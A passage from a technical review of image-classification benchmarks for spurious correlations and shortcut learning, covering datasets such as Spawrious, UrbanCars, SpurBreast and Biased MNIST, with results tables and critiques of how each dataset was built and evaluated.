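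This is a fair defence of mixed data, but the noise also leaves the true correlation strength unknown, and a few errors can greatly distort a small group, as with CelebA's blond men. If the 1% version of the indoor/outdoor task is split evenly between cats and dogs, it has about 840 outdoor dogs and 8 or 9 indoor ones. If 1% of the "outdoor" dogs were really indoors, the number of indoor dogs would roughly double.

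NICO's annotators checked each picture against its query, but the contexts overlap. The cat class has separate contexts for "in river" (141 images) and "in water" (50 images). Its "eating" and "at home" contexts also overlap, since many cats eat at home. A test on an unseen context may therefore include scenes that also appeared in training. NICO++ reduces this problem by merging similar contexts, so that "water" covers swimming, pools and rivers.

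Other contexts describe the object rather than its surroundings. Bears can be "black", "brown" or "white", boats can be "sailboat" or "yacht", and a bus can be a "double decker". If a network is trained on brown bears and tested on white ones, the test animals look different and are probably another species, so its errors don't show that it relied on the background. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) set out to test networks on unfamiliar backgrounds and found that few of the contexts for NICO's animals are distinct environments. It therefore ignored the context labels and divided the images by colour.

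Search engines may add their own bias. They tend to rank pictures highly when the accompanying text matches the query, and people are more likely to mention a setting when it is prominent or surprising. The results for "dog on grass" may therefore show more grass than most photographs of dogs on lawns, which would make the context easier for a model to use as a shortcut. Annotators can reject pictures that don't match the query, and for NICO++ they rejected more than three quarters. But they can't recover the ordinary photographs that the search engine ranked too low to be downloaded.

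Searching doesn't fully solve the problem of rare combinations either. Four of the ten contexts for rats in NICO have only 50 images each. If researchers used one of these as a test group, the measured accuracy of a network with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Whether these collections contain a spurious correlation

Lynch and colleagues object that WILDS, NICO and MetaShift label images by environment but do not explicitly create a spurious correlation between environment and class. They give the example of FMoW, where the mix of classes differs between Africa and the rest of the world, but the test images come from later years than the training images and do not reverse that correlation.

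The objection is convincing for WILDS, where the split follows the metadata and nobody has checked that some attribute changes its relation to the class. For MetaShift and NICO, it applies only to some splits. MetaShift's indoor/outdoor task correlates the setting with the animal in up to 99% of the training photographs and removes the correlation at test. He and colleagues designed NICO's adversarial split to test a class in contexts that belonged to other classes in training. These collections are better understood as material from which researchers can build a correlation, so a paper that reports a score "on NICO" needs to state which split it used.

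Lynch and colleagues also apply their own definition inconsistently. It requires the correlation between a background and a class to be positive in training and negative at test. The test correlation is zero in Waterbirds and stays positive in CelebA, but they count both as benchmarks with spurious correlations in their comparison. MetaShift's indoor/outdoor task has a balanced test set, like Waterbirds, so it should count too.

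### Selection by scanner in SpurBreast

Metadata can produce a very strong shortcut when researchers deliberately select for one. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) does this with magnetic resonance images from more than 900 breast cancer patients at one hospital. The network has to decide whether a single scan slice contains a tumour.

Won and colleagues set aside 150 randomly chosen patients for testing. They then chose the training and validation slices so that all tumour slices came from patients with one value of a recorded feature and all tumour-free slices came from patients with another. For example, the tumour slices came from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field and the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

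| Feature tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% |
| Surgery type | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |

With field strength as the shortcut, the network classified almost every validation slice correctly but did no better than guessing on the test patients. Won and colleagues repeated this experiment ten times with different patients and got similar results. They could not tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye, so inspecting the images would not have revealed the shortcut.

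All four features had a correlation strength of 100%, but only field strength caused a collapse. Field strength affects the whole image, whereas a patient's ethnicity or future surgery probably leaves little trace in a single slice. Researchers who select images by metadata therefore need to check that a network can detect the recorded attribute. Otherwise, a good test score may only mean that there was no usable shortcut. Field strength may also be a proxy for other differences between the machines, such as their model or settings.

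SpurBreast includes a second dataset with an equally strong effect, in which images with tumours are one way up and those without are the other way up. Won and colleagues created this difference by flipping images, so the dataset is closer to Coloured MNIST than to datasets selected by metadata.

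## Images made by text-to-image models

Selecting photographs by context works only if enough photographs exist of the object in the context a researcher wants. With a text-to-image model, researchers can instead generate thousands of images of, for example, bulldogs in a jungle. Lynch and colleagues made every image in the Spawrious dataset this way.

### From prompt to picture

Spawrious has four classes, all dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador), and its spurious attribute is the background (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain or snow). Lynch and colleagues chose dog breeds because they look fairly similar, which keeps the task from being trivial. For each pair of breed and background, their template combines four settings for fur colour (black, brown, white or unspecified), three for pose (sitting, running or unspecified) and six for time of day and weather, giving 72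 prompts. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and filtered them with the captioning model ViT-GPT2.

The result is 152,064 images, which matches two sets of 3,168 for each of the 24 pairs, or 44 images per prompt in each set.

All four breeds have the same number of images, so class imbalance can't contribute to the errors as it does in Waterbirds and CelebA. Each test set has about 25,000 images when loaded with the code that Lynch published, so the sampling error of an accuracy near 70% is only about 0.3 percentage points.

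### One-to-one correlations

In a *one-to-one* (O2O) correlation, each class has its own spurious background. Spawrious has three O2O splits, named Easy, Medium and Hard. This is the Hard one:

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | Snow |
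| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Jungle |

In the bulldog row, the first environment has 3,072 bulldogs in the jungle and 96 on the beach (97% jungle), and the second has 2,756 and 412 (87%). The pooled correlation strength is 92%. The beach appears equally often with every breed, so it doesn't help predict the class, and a network has to use the dog itself to classify those images. The correlation strength differs between the two environments so that methods such as IRM can detect that the correlation is unstable.

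All the test bulldogs are on mountains, the usual background for dachshunds in training. A classifier that used only the background, and guessed the breed when the background was a beach, would be right on about 94% of the training images and none of the test images. The Waterbirds training set includes 56 waterbirds on land, but no training image here shows a bulldog on a mountain, so giving more weight to rare groups can only emphasise dogs on the beach.

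O2O-Medium differs only in that its test corgis are in snow, a background no breed has in training. A quarter of its test images therefore measure how well the network classifies dogs against an unfamiliar background, while the other three quarters have a background associated with a different breed in training.

### Many-to-many correlations

A *many-to-many* (M2M) correlation links a group of classes to a group of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues motivate it with animals that migrate. Two species live in one pair of habitats during summer and two others live in another pair, and in winter they change places. One of the three M2M splits looks like this:

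| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Dirt | Jungle | Snow and beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Dirt | Snow and beach |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Dirt and jungle |
| Corgi | Beach | Snow | Dirt and jungle |

Within one training environment, the background identifies the breed exactly. Across both environments, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt equally often, so the background narrows the choice to two breeds and the network needs the dog's appearance to decide between them. A network that learned to combine background and appearance in this way would classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, because it would label a bulldog in snow as a labrador or a corgi.

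Dirt appears with bulldogs in one environment and dachshunds in the other, which could help a method reject that particular link. But dirt and jungle always indicate one of these two breeds. This group-level correlation is 100% in both environments, so a method that looks for relationships that hold everywhere has no basis for rejecting it. Only outside knowledge, such as a network's earlier training on photographs of dogs, provides a basis for classifying the images by the dog rather than the scenery.

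This also makes the migration story less realistic. In a real survey, some animals would probably stay behind or arrive early, and a few images of them would provide the counterexamples that the M2M splits lack.

### Results by split and method

Lynch and colleagues compared ERM with five other methods using networks pretrained on ImageNet. CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, penalise differences in feature distributions between environments. The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18, with the average for the larger ResNet-50 in the last column.

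| Method | O2O Easy | O2O Medium | O2O Hard | M2M Easy | M2M Medium | M2M Hard | Average | ResNet-50 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| GroupDRO | 68.7% | 71.9% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 52.1% | 52.8% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| IRM | 71.3% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 73.3% | 42.4% | 44.5% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 83.9% | 74.0% | 72.2% | 79.9% | 58.1% | 56.5% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
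| CausIRL | 84.2% | 73.5% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 82.9% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

All methods scored 98% to 99% on images from the training distribution, so the low scores come from the change of background. The low scores are still far above the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get, which means the networks also used the dog.

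The ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE was best on ResNet-18, almost nine points ahead of ERM, but tied with ERM on ResNet-50. CORAL and CausIRL led ERM by about seven points on both. Some comparisons are too noisy to interpret. For example, ERM's ResNet-50 score on O2O-Hard is given as 71.32% ± 0.09. The second number is probably a fraction, which would mean the variation between runs is nine points.

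Lynch and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on held-out training data. On Coloured MNIST, that criterion favoured models that relied on colour, because a quarter of the labels didn't match the shape. Spawrious has no deliberate label noise, so the criterion doesn't penalise a model for relying on the dog.

No method exceeded 70% on M2M-Hard in the original experiments, but newer networks have. *$A^2$* (2026) reports that DFR scored 88.0% on M2M-Hard and 95.7% on O2O-Hard with the largest version of DINOv2, a family of pretrained vision transformers, and 73.4% and 86.1% with the smallest. In a simpler baseline that used a crop from the centre of each image, the largest network scored lower on M2M-Hard (61.4%) than the smallest (68.4%), so a larger network doesn't remove the shortcut by itself. DFR's advantage also depends on which images it uses to retrain the last layer, since the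 ordinary training set contains none of the test combinations.

### Difficulty defined by ERM's failures

The Easy, Medium and Hard splits have the same correlation strength and differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds. Lynch and colleagues chose O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard during early experiments, then tried 20 random combinations for each type of correlation to find the other four splits. They assigned the difficulty levels according to ERM's accuracy and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences in difficulty.

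Choosing splits from the combinations where ERM scored lowest may exaggerate the benefit of other methods. Some of those low scores may be partly due to unlucky training runs, so the selection puts ERM at a disadvantage against methods that weren't used in it. The order of difficulty can also change with the network. On ResNet-50, ERM scored higher on M2M-Hard (58.7%) than on M2M-Medium (53.1%).

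The paper's table of splits and Lynch's code use the same M2M names for different backgrounds. The table places bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow for M2M-Hard, but the code places them in dirt and jungle, which the table calls M2M-Easy. The other two names are also mismatched. One of the paper's figures agrees with the code, describing labradors in snow as part of the M2M-Hard training data. ERM's accuracy on ResNet-50 differs by 25 points between the splits reported as Easy and Hard, so papers that compare M2M scores need to list the backgrounds they used.

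### What the caption filter misses

The published code requires only the keyword "dog" in a caption, although a comment in the code describes a check for both object and background. The filter therefore misses wrong backgrounds as well as wrong breeds. For example, an image meant to show a dog in a jungle would pass even if it showed the dog on a lawn.

The filter, which has no equivalent for camera-trap photographs, also favours dogs that a captioning program can easily recognise, and the prompt template specifies a close-up. The images therefore probably underrepresent distant or half-hidden dogs, which would be harder to classify and might lead a network to rely more on the background.

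The high accuracy on the training distribution is some evidence that the labels are reliable. In the M2M splits, the background can't separate a bulldog from a dachshund, so a network can reach 98% only if the dogs themselves differ consistently. In O2O-Hard, about 8% of the training images are on the beach. An overall error rate of 2% on similar held-out images would mean that the network classified at least three quarters of the beach images correctly, even if every error were on a beach image. The generator therefore draws recognisably different dogs for each breed name. A dog expert might still disagree with the names, and Lynch and colleagues report no human check of the breeds.

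Human screening can be much stricter. For *Lacking Data?* (2025), people discarded 84% of the muskox pictures made by DALL-E 2, another text-to-image model, as unrealistic. The rate of unrealistic images is probably lower for Spawrious, because some of the muskox prompts asked for a directly overhead view and muskoxen are less familiar than dogs. The Spawrious code counts rejected batches, but the Spawrious paper doesn't report the count or estimate how many bad images remain.

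### Cues added by the generator

The six backgrounds include objects and activities as well as terrain. The snow prompt includes a cabin and a snowball, the desert prompt includes cactuses, and the beach prompt has the dog playing fetch near a pier. A network might rely on the cabin instead of the snow. Playing fetch can also change the dog's posture, so the beach images that are supposed to make a network rely on the dog may show it in an unusual position. Some prompts are contradictory, such as those that combine a hot, dry desert with a rainy day, and the generator has to resolve the conflict somehow.

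A more serious possibility is that the generator draws some breeds badly in some settings. Its training photographs probably include few bulldogs in jungles. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on scenes that contradict ordinary experience, and every model scored lower on these than on normal scenes. Rewording the names of objects and attributes raised scores, which suggests that learned associations with the original names had interfered. The effect in Spawrious may be small, because the paper's prompts changed the rules of the world and were much stranger than a dachshund in snow.

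Ordinary defects could cause the same problem if they are more common in some groups than in others. *SynArtifact* (2024) classifies errors in images from several generators, including Stable Diffusion v1.4. These errors include distorted, missing or duplicated parts, and attributes attached to the wrong object, as when a request for a white dog in front of a brown cabin produces a brown dog.

ERM's errors on O2O-Hard suggest that poor drawing isn't the main cause of its low scores. ERM most often mistook dachshunds for labradors, and the test dachshunds are in snow, the background of most labradors in the training set. Poor drawing alone would be unlikely to produce errors that follow the background so closely. But it can add to the effect of the correlation, since a network may rely more on the background when the dog is unclear. Training a network on equal numbers of all 24 pairs of breed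 and background and measuring its accuracy on each would show which pairs are hard to recognise even without a correlation.

Researchers also can't easily move the same dog to a new background, because the generator draws the whole picture at once. To separate dogs from backgrounds, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses two segmentation models and accepts a mask only if both agree. This check is more careful than a caption check, but it doesn't verify the breed because the search term is again just "dog".

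### Later generated images and their checks

Several later projects use generated images to test existing models or repair biased ones, without building a new training set around a chosen correlation. Their quality checks depend on the purpose.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, generate extra training images that combine the class-defining part of a picture with elements from other classes. They discard unsuitable images using the ERM model's predicted probabilities and a measure of which parts of each image influenced the prediction. This filtering checks an image's composition more directly than a caption does, but it relies on the outputs of the biased model they want to repair.

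*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on pictures from Spurious ImageNet, a set of photographs that contain a spurious feature but not the object it usually accompanies. Some of those photographs misled one classifier but not another. The generated images resembled the photographs and misled different classifiers more consistently. They are therefore useful for exposing a known shortcut, but consistent failure is not evidence of realism, because an exaggerated feature could also cause it.

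*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of changes, using diffusion models, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, to vary backgrounds, textures and materials. Accuracy fell by up to 60% for models ranging from ResNets to CLIP. These models had not been trained on generated images for the test, so the fall may reflect both the unusual backgrounds and an unfamiliar style of image. Spawrious avoids this ambiguity because its training and test images come from the same generator.

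The style of generated images can by itself affect how well models recognize them. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) cites a study by Borji in which recognition models did significantly worse on pictures from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney than on real ImageNet photographs. Generators have improved since then, but *DRAGON* (2025), a collection of images from 25 diffusion models, includes many unrealistic pictures. Its builders automatically expanded short prompts to get better images, but they warn that this sometimes changed a prompt's meaning, so a picture may not show the class in its label.

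*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) found potential spurious correlations at similar rates in real and generated images, flagging 36% of 50,000 ImageNet test images and 41% and 34% of the images in two sets from Stable Diffusion. However, the sets had different subjects, and segmentation programs can fail more often on generated images, so the similar rates don't establish that models fail for the same reasons on real and generated images. A more direct test would be to train one network on Spawrious and another on photographs of the same breeds, with the same correlation between breed and background, then compare their errors on real dogs in unusual places.

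## Datasets with several shortcuts at once

Spawrious, Waterbirds and CelebA each test for one spurious attribute that its builders chose, but real photographs usually contain several. A method that stops a network from using the background may leave it relying on another cue that nobody labelled, so the method looks better on these datasets than it is.

A dataset built around one shortcut can contain a second. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with 40% smaller birds. Most of the birds were landbirds, so the majority class became a shortcut alongside the background.

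### Cars, scenes and roadside objects

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study two shortcuts under controlled conditions. The task is to classify a car as "urban" or "country" by its body type. Each image is a composite with the car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object on the right.

| Part of the image | Urban | Country | Source collection |
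|---|---|---|---|
| Car (core feature) | Sedans, hatchbacks | Trucks, vans | Stanford Cars |
| Background | Alleys, crosswalks | Forest roads, field roads | Places |
| Object | Fire hydrants, stop signs | Cows, horses | LVIS |

The car, background and object each take one of two values, which gives eight groups. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images. Li and colleagues drew the two cues independently within each class, so both match in 90.25% of images (0.95 × 0.95), only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. With about 8,000 training images, neither cue matches in roughly ten images per class. The validation and test sets are balanced.

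Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only those rarest groups, so Li and colleagues added three measures. Each is the accuracy on one kind of image minus the *in-distribution accuracy*, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set. The *background gap* uses images where only the background is unusual, the *object gap* uses images where only the object is, and the *combined gap* uses images where both are.

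For example, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points. Its accuracy was therefore 82.3% with an unusual background, 86.4% with an unusual object and 28.4% with both. The accuracy $a$ on images with two usual cues follows from the weighted average:

$$97.6 = 0.9025\,a + 0.0475 \times 82.3 + 0.0475 \times 86.4 + 0.0025 \times 28.4$$

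This gives $a \approx 99.2\%$. The other two gaps add up to 26.5 points, far less than the combined gap. When only the background is misleading, the object still indicates the right answer, but when both are misleading, the network can get the right answer only from the car.

### Labels for only one of the cues

Li and colleagues then gave several methods the labels for the background, the object or both. SUBG, in the table below, discards training images until all the groups defined by those labels are equally large.

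| Method | Labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
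| DFR | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| SUBG | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

When given labels for one cue, every method narrowed the gap for that cue and widened the gap for the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each gap is measured on about 250 of the 1,000 test images, so its standard error is roughly two points. Most of the changes are too large to be chance, but DFR with background labels widened the object gap by only 2.4 points, which could be chance.

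These figures also show how much a benchmark with one known shortcut could overstate the benefit of GroupDRO. Suppose researchers knew only about the background shortcut and tested on unusual backgrounds, with the objects still matching the car 95% of the time. ERM would score 79.6% and GroupDRO with background labels 89.2%. On unusual objects with mostly usual backgrounds, which the researchers would not think to test, GroupDRO would lower accuracy from ERM's 83.5% to 67.6%.

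With labels for both cues, GroupDRO largely solved the problem, but its in-distribution accuracy fell by six points. SUBG's fell much more, probably because equalising the eight groups leaves only about 80 images, ten per group.

### Lost support or stronger reliance

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as stronger reliance on the other cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a different explanation, in which the network relies on the other cue no more than before. In a simplified linear model, each feature contributes a fixed amount of evidence, and the classifier is right when the total is positive:

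$$\text{total} = e_{\text{core}} + \sum_{j \in H} e_j - \sum_{j \in D} e_j$$

Here $e_{\text{core}}$ is the evidence from the core feature and $e_j$ the evidence from cue $j$. In a given group, the cues that the classifier still uses belong to $H$ if they support the right class and to $D$ if they mislead. In one version of the model, a cue with correlation strength $\rho$ contributes $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$, or about 2.9 when $\rho = 0.95$.

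As an invented example, let the car contribute 2 units of evidence and each cue 3:

| Image | Both cues in use | Background no longer in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the background unusual | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the object unusual | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The object has a weight of 3 in both columns. Images with an unusual object go from right to wrong because the background no longer helps the car outweigh the object. The hardest images improve from −4 to −1 but are still misclassified. In this model, worst-group accuracy can never fall when the classifier stops using a shortcut, but the accuracy of individual groups can. Some shortcuts can also remain, as long as the core feature outweighs all of them together.

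Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory and draft the proofs, then checked the decision rule on simulated data, where it disagreed with fitted models in 0.39% of 7,680 cases. Results on images also mostly agreed with the rule. For Waterbirds-2S, Alavi added a second cue to the Waterbirds design, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the class in 90% of training images. Randomising the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the class. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did not match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks, and 98.2% with both randomised.

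The effect was larger in a task that used photographs of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Randomising a helpful cue while another still misled the network led to an average loss of 32.7 points. Subtracting the support that the cue had given each image predicted the size of the changes well, with a correlation of 0.85. Groups in which only randomised cues misled the network were predicted to be unaffected, but they lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this loss to animals that the network could not recognise without the cues.

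Lost support therefore probably explains much of the pattern in UrbanCars. Reliance on the other cue may also grow, which researchers could test by swapping only the object in each test image and comparing how much the network's output changes before and after mitigation. The distinction matters little to users, since accuracy falls on some images either way, but it matters to anyone designing a better method.

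### Shortcuts that a network learns early or late

Some methods try to find the minority groups without attribute labels. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network briefly, treats the images that the network gets wrong as the minority, and shows them more often in a second round of training. EIIL also trains a network briefly, but then searches for a way to divide the images into groups so that the network's predictions are least stable across them. Both methods assume that the briefly trained network has learned the shortcut and little else.

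With two shortcuts, the result depends on when the first round stops. Li and colleagues compared the predictions of an ERM network with the labels for each cue. After one pass through UrbanCars, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, each figure was about 71%. The gaps of JTT and EIIL changed accordingly:

| Method | Passes in the first round | Background gap | Object gap |
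|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 |

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, argue that such methods have an advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA because networks learn the simple spurious attributes in those datasets very early. To test the effect of timing, they built SpuCoSun, part of the same SpuCo project as SpuCoAnimals, described below. Its four classes are kinds of place (recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure), and a text-to-image model adds an object that matches the place in 98.5% of training images. The "fast" version has one kind of object for each kind of place, such as a golf ball for recreational places, while the "slow" version has three, such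 as a basketball, a golf ball and a tennis ball. The versions are otherwise identical. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | Yes | 66.0% | 67.6% |

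The slower shortcut did less harm to ERM, but JTT and SPARE, which groups images by the outputs of a network early in training, did worse on it than on the faster one. Joshi and colleagues also found that these methods placed more of the minority images in the majority groups in the slow version, which supports the proposed mechanism. The evidence is weaker for EIIL, which did no worse on the slow version and scored slightly higher than GroupDRO there.

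The experiment shows that timing can matter, but it doesn't measure how much Waterbirds and CelebA benefit these methods. On Waterbirds, SPARE had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods tested (91.6%), as expected if the argument is right. On CelebA, however, it scored 86.5%, behind PDE at 91.0%. JTT was only three points ahead of ERM on both datasets.

SpuCoAnimals, from the same paper, uses ImageNet photographs instead of composites. It has four classes and eight groups:

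| Class | Usual background | Unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | Land | Water |
| Waterbirds | Water | Land |
| Small dogs | Indoors | Outdoors |
| Big dogs | Outdoors | Indoors |

Each class has 10,500 training images, 20 on the usual background for every one on the unusual background. The dataset combines two different shortcuts, but each shortcut applies to only two of the classes, so no image has two labelled cues that could conflict. It therefore can't be used to test for the effect found on UrbanCars. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, and the best method, PDE, reached 70.1%.

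Joshi and colleagues also revisited UrbanCars, trying 16 random hyperparameter settings per method. Their worst-group accuracies were on average 23 points higher than the earlier ones, and up to 37 points higher. ERM reached 56.8%, whereas Alavi, who kept the network from the last epoch, measured 20.0%. Part of the original failure was therefore due to tuning. But this tuning used a validation set with labels for both cues, so it doesn't help a user who is unaware of one of them.

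### Digits with up to seven biases

Digit datasets can hold more cues than photographs because researchers can add more patterns around the digit. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, placed each digit in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid and made seven properties depend on the digit: its colour and position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting figures in the other cells. Each property has ten values and takes the one tied to the digit in 70% of training images and in 10% of test images, which is chance level.

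This table shows mean accuracy over groups. On the digit dataset, Biased MNIST, GroupDRO received labels for one property at a time, and its score is the average over the seven properties.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| GroupDRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| Extra weight on small groups | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 77.8% | 56.6% |

The two methods that use attribute labels did well on CelebA but worse than ERM on the digits. They reduced reliance on the labelled property but still exploited the unlabelled ones. Labelling all seven properties didn't solve the problem, because seven properties with ten values each have ten million combinations, which leaves almost every group empty. LfF, which needs no attribute labels, gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong.

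Digit position was an exception. Shrestha and colleagues found that their network made little use of it, even without labels for it. When they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the accuracy gap between digits in usual and unusual positions rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6. As with the scans in SpurBreast, a network must be able to detect a cue for the cue to affect its predictions.

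LfF's success may also depend on all seven cues being equally strong. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) makes this objection and introduces Multi-Color MNIST, in which the colours of the left and right halves of the background predict the digit with different strengths. LfF discovers only the stronger cue on this dataset. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses Multi-Color MNIST, but trains a separate auxiliary classifier for each of the two colours, so its method relies on both cues being known in advance.

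Some datasets have similar names but different cues, so scores on them are not comparable. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses "BiasedMNIST" for an older set whose only cue is the background colour, while *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) describes a Biased MNIST with seven cues, including the digit's size and an accompanying letter. Multi-bias MNIST, in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022), includes items of clothing and Japanese and English characters.

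### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from carton factories' websites, but none of the validation photographs do. For ImageNet-W, the team overlaid a similar transparent watermark on every validation image in all 1,000 classes.

A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points for the ResNet-50. It also rose by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet, perhaps because watermarked cartons are common on the web. The overall drop in accuracy overstates the shortcut's effect. The ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the characters probably also caused errors by obscuring or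 distorting other objects.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues again report that reducing one shortcut amplifies others, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. For instance, training on images with altered textures increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

### What remains artificial

All these training sets use cues chosen in advance, and a method can do better if its designers know what they are. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains on images with swapped backgrounds and objects, and its gaps on UrbanCars were only −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 points. It needs no labels for individual images, but its designers have to know which cues to swap. Swapping is easy in the composites because the object is always to the right of the car.

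Alavi measured how much such knowledge helps. A program searched a network's mistakes for possible shortcuts and then edited the training images to remove them. When the edits used the exact operations that had produced UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy on that dataset was 94.1%. When an image generator made the edits instead, accuracy was 72.0%, below GroupDRO's 80.5%. On CelebA, where no exact operations exist, the generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below ERM.

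Two cues may also be too few to reveal some problems. When Alavi increased the number of added cues in the cat-and-dog task from four to eight, randomising a single cue rarely changed a prediction, because the combined effect of the others outweighed it. In three of five runs, a search for cues that change predictions found none of the eight. A real photograph may well contain that many usable cues. If so, a network could pass a separate test for each cue while relying on all of them together.

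The cues in UrbanCars are independent within each class, which is convenient but often unrealistic. Cows tend to appear with rural backgrounds, whatever the type of car. If background and object always went together in UrbanCars, about 400 training images would have two unusual cues instead of 20, and none would have just one. Balancing the backgrounds would then balance the objects as well, and GroupDRO could remove both shortcuts with labels for only one. GroupDRO's success on CelebA with labels for lipstick instead of gender is a partial example. UrbanCars is therefore a better model of unrelated cues, such as a background and a watermark, than of cues that belong to the same scene.

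## Taxonomies of shift and the suites built on them

Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious all test for shortcuts, but they differ in class balance, in how rare some attributes are, and in whether the test images show anything absent from the training images. Several teams have sorted such differences into types and built suites of datasets to find out which types a training method can handle.

### Four basic shifts

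Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, introduced SubpopBench, a suite for *subpopulation shift*, in which the shares of some groups change between training and test data. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of class $y$ as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

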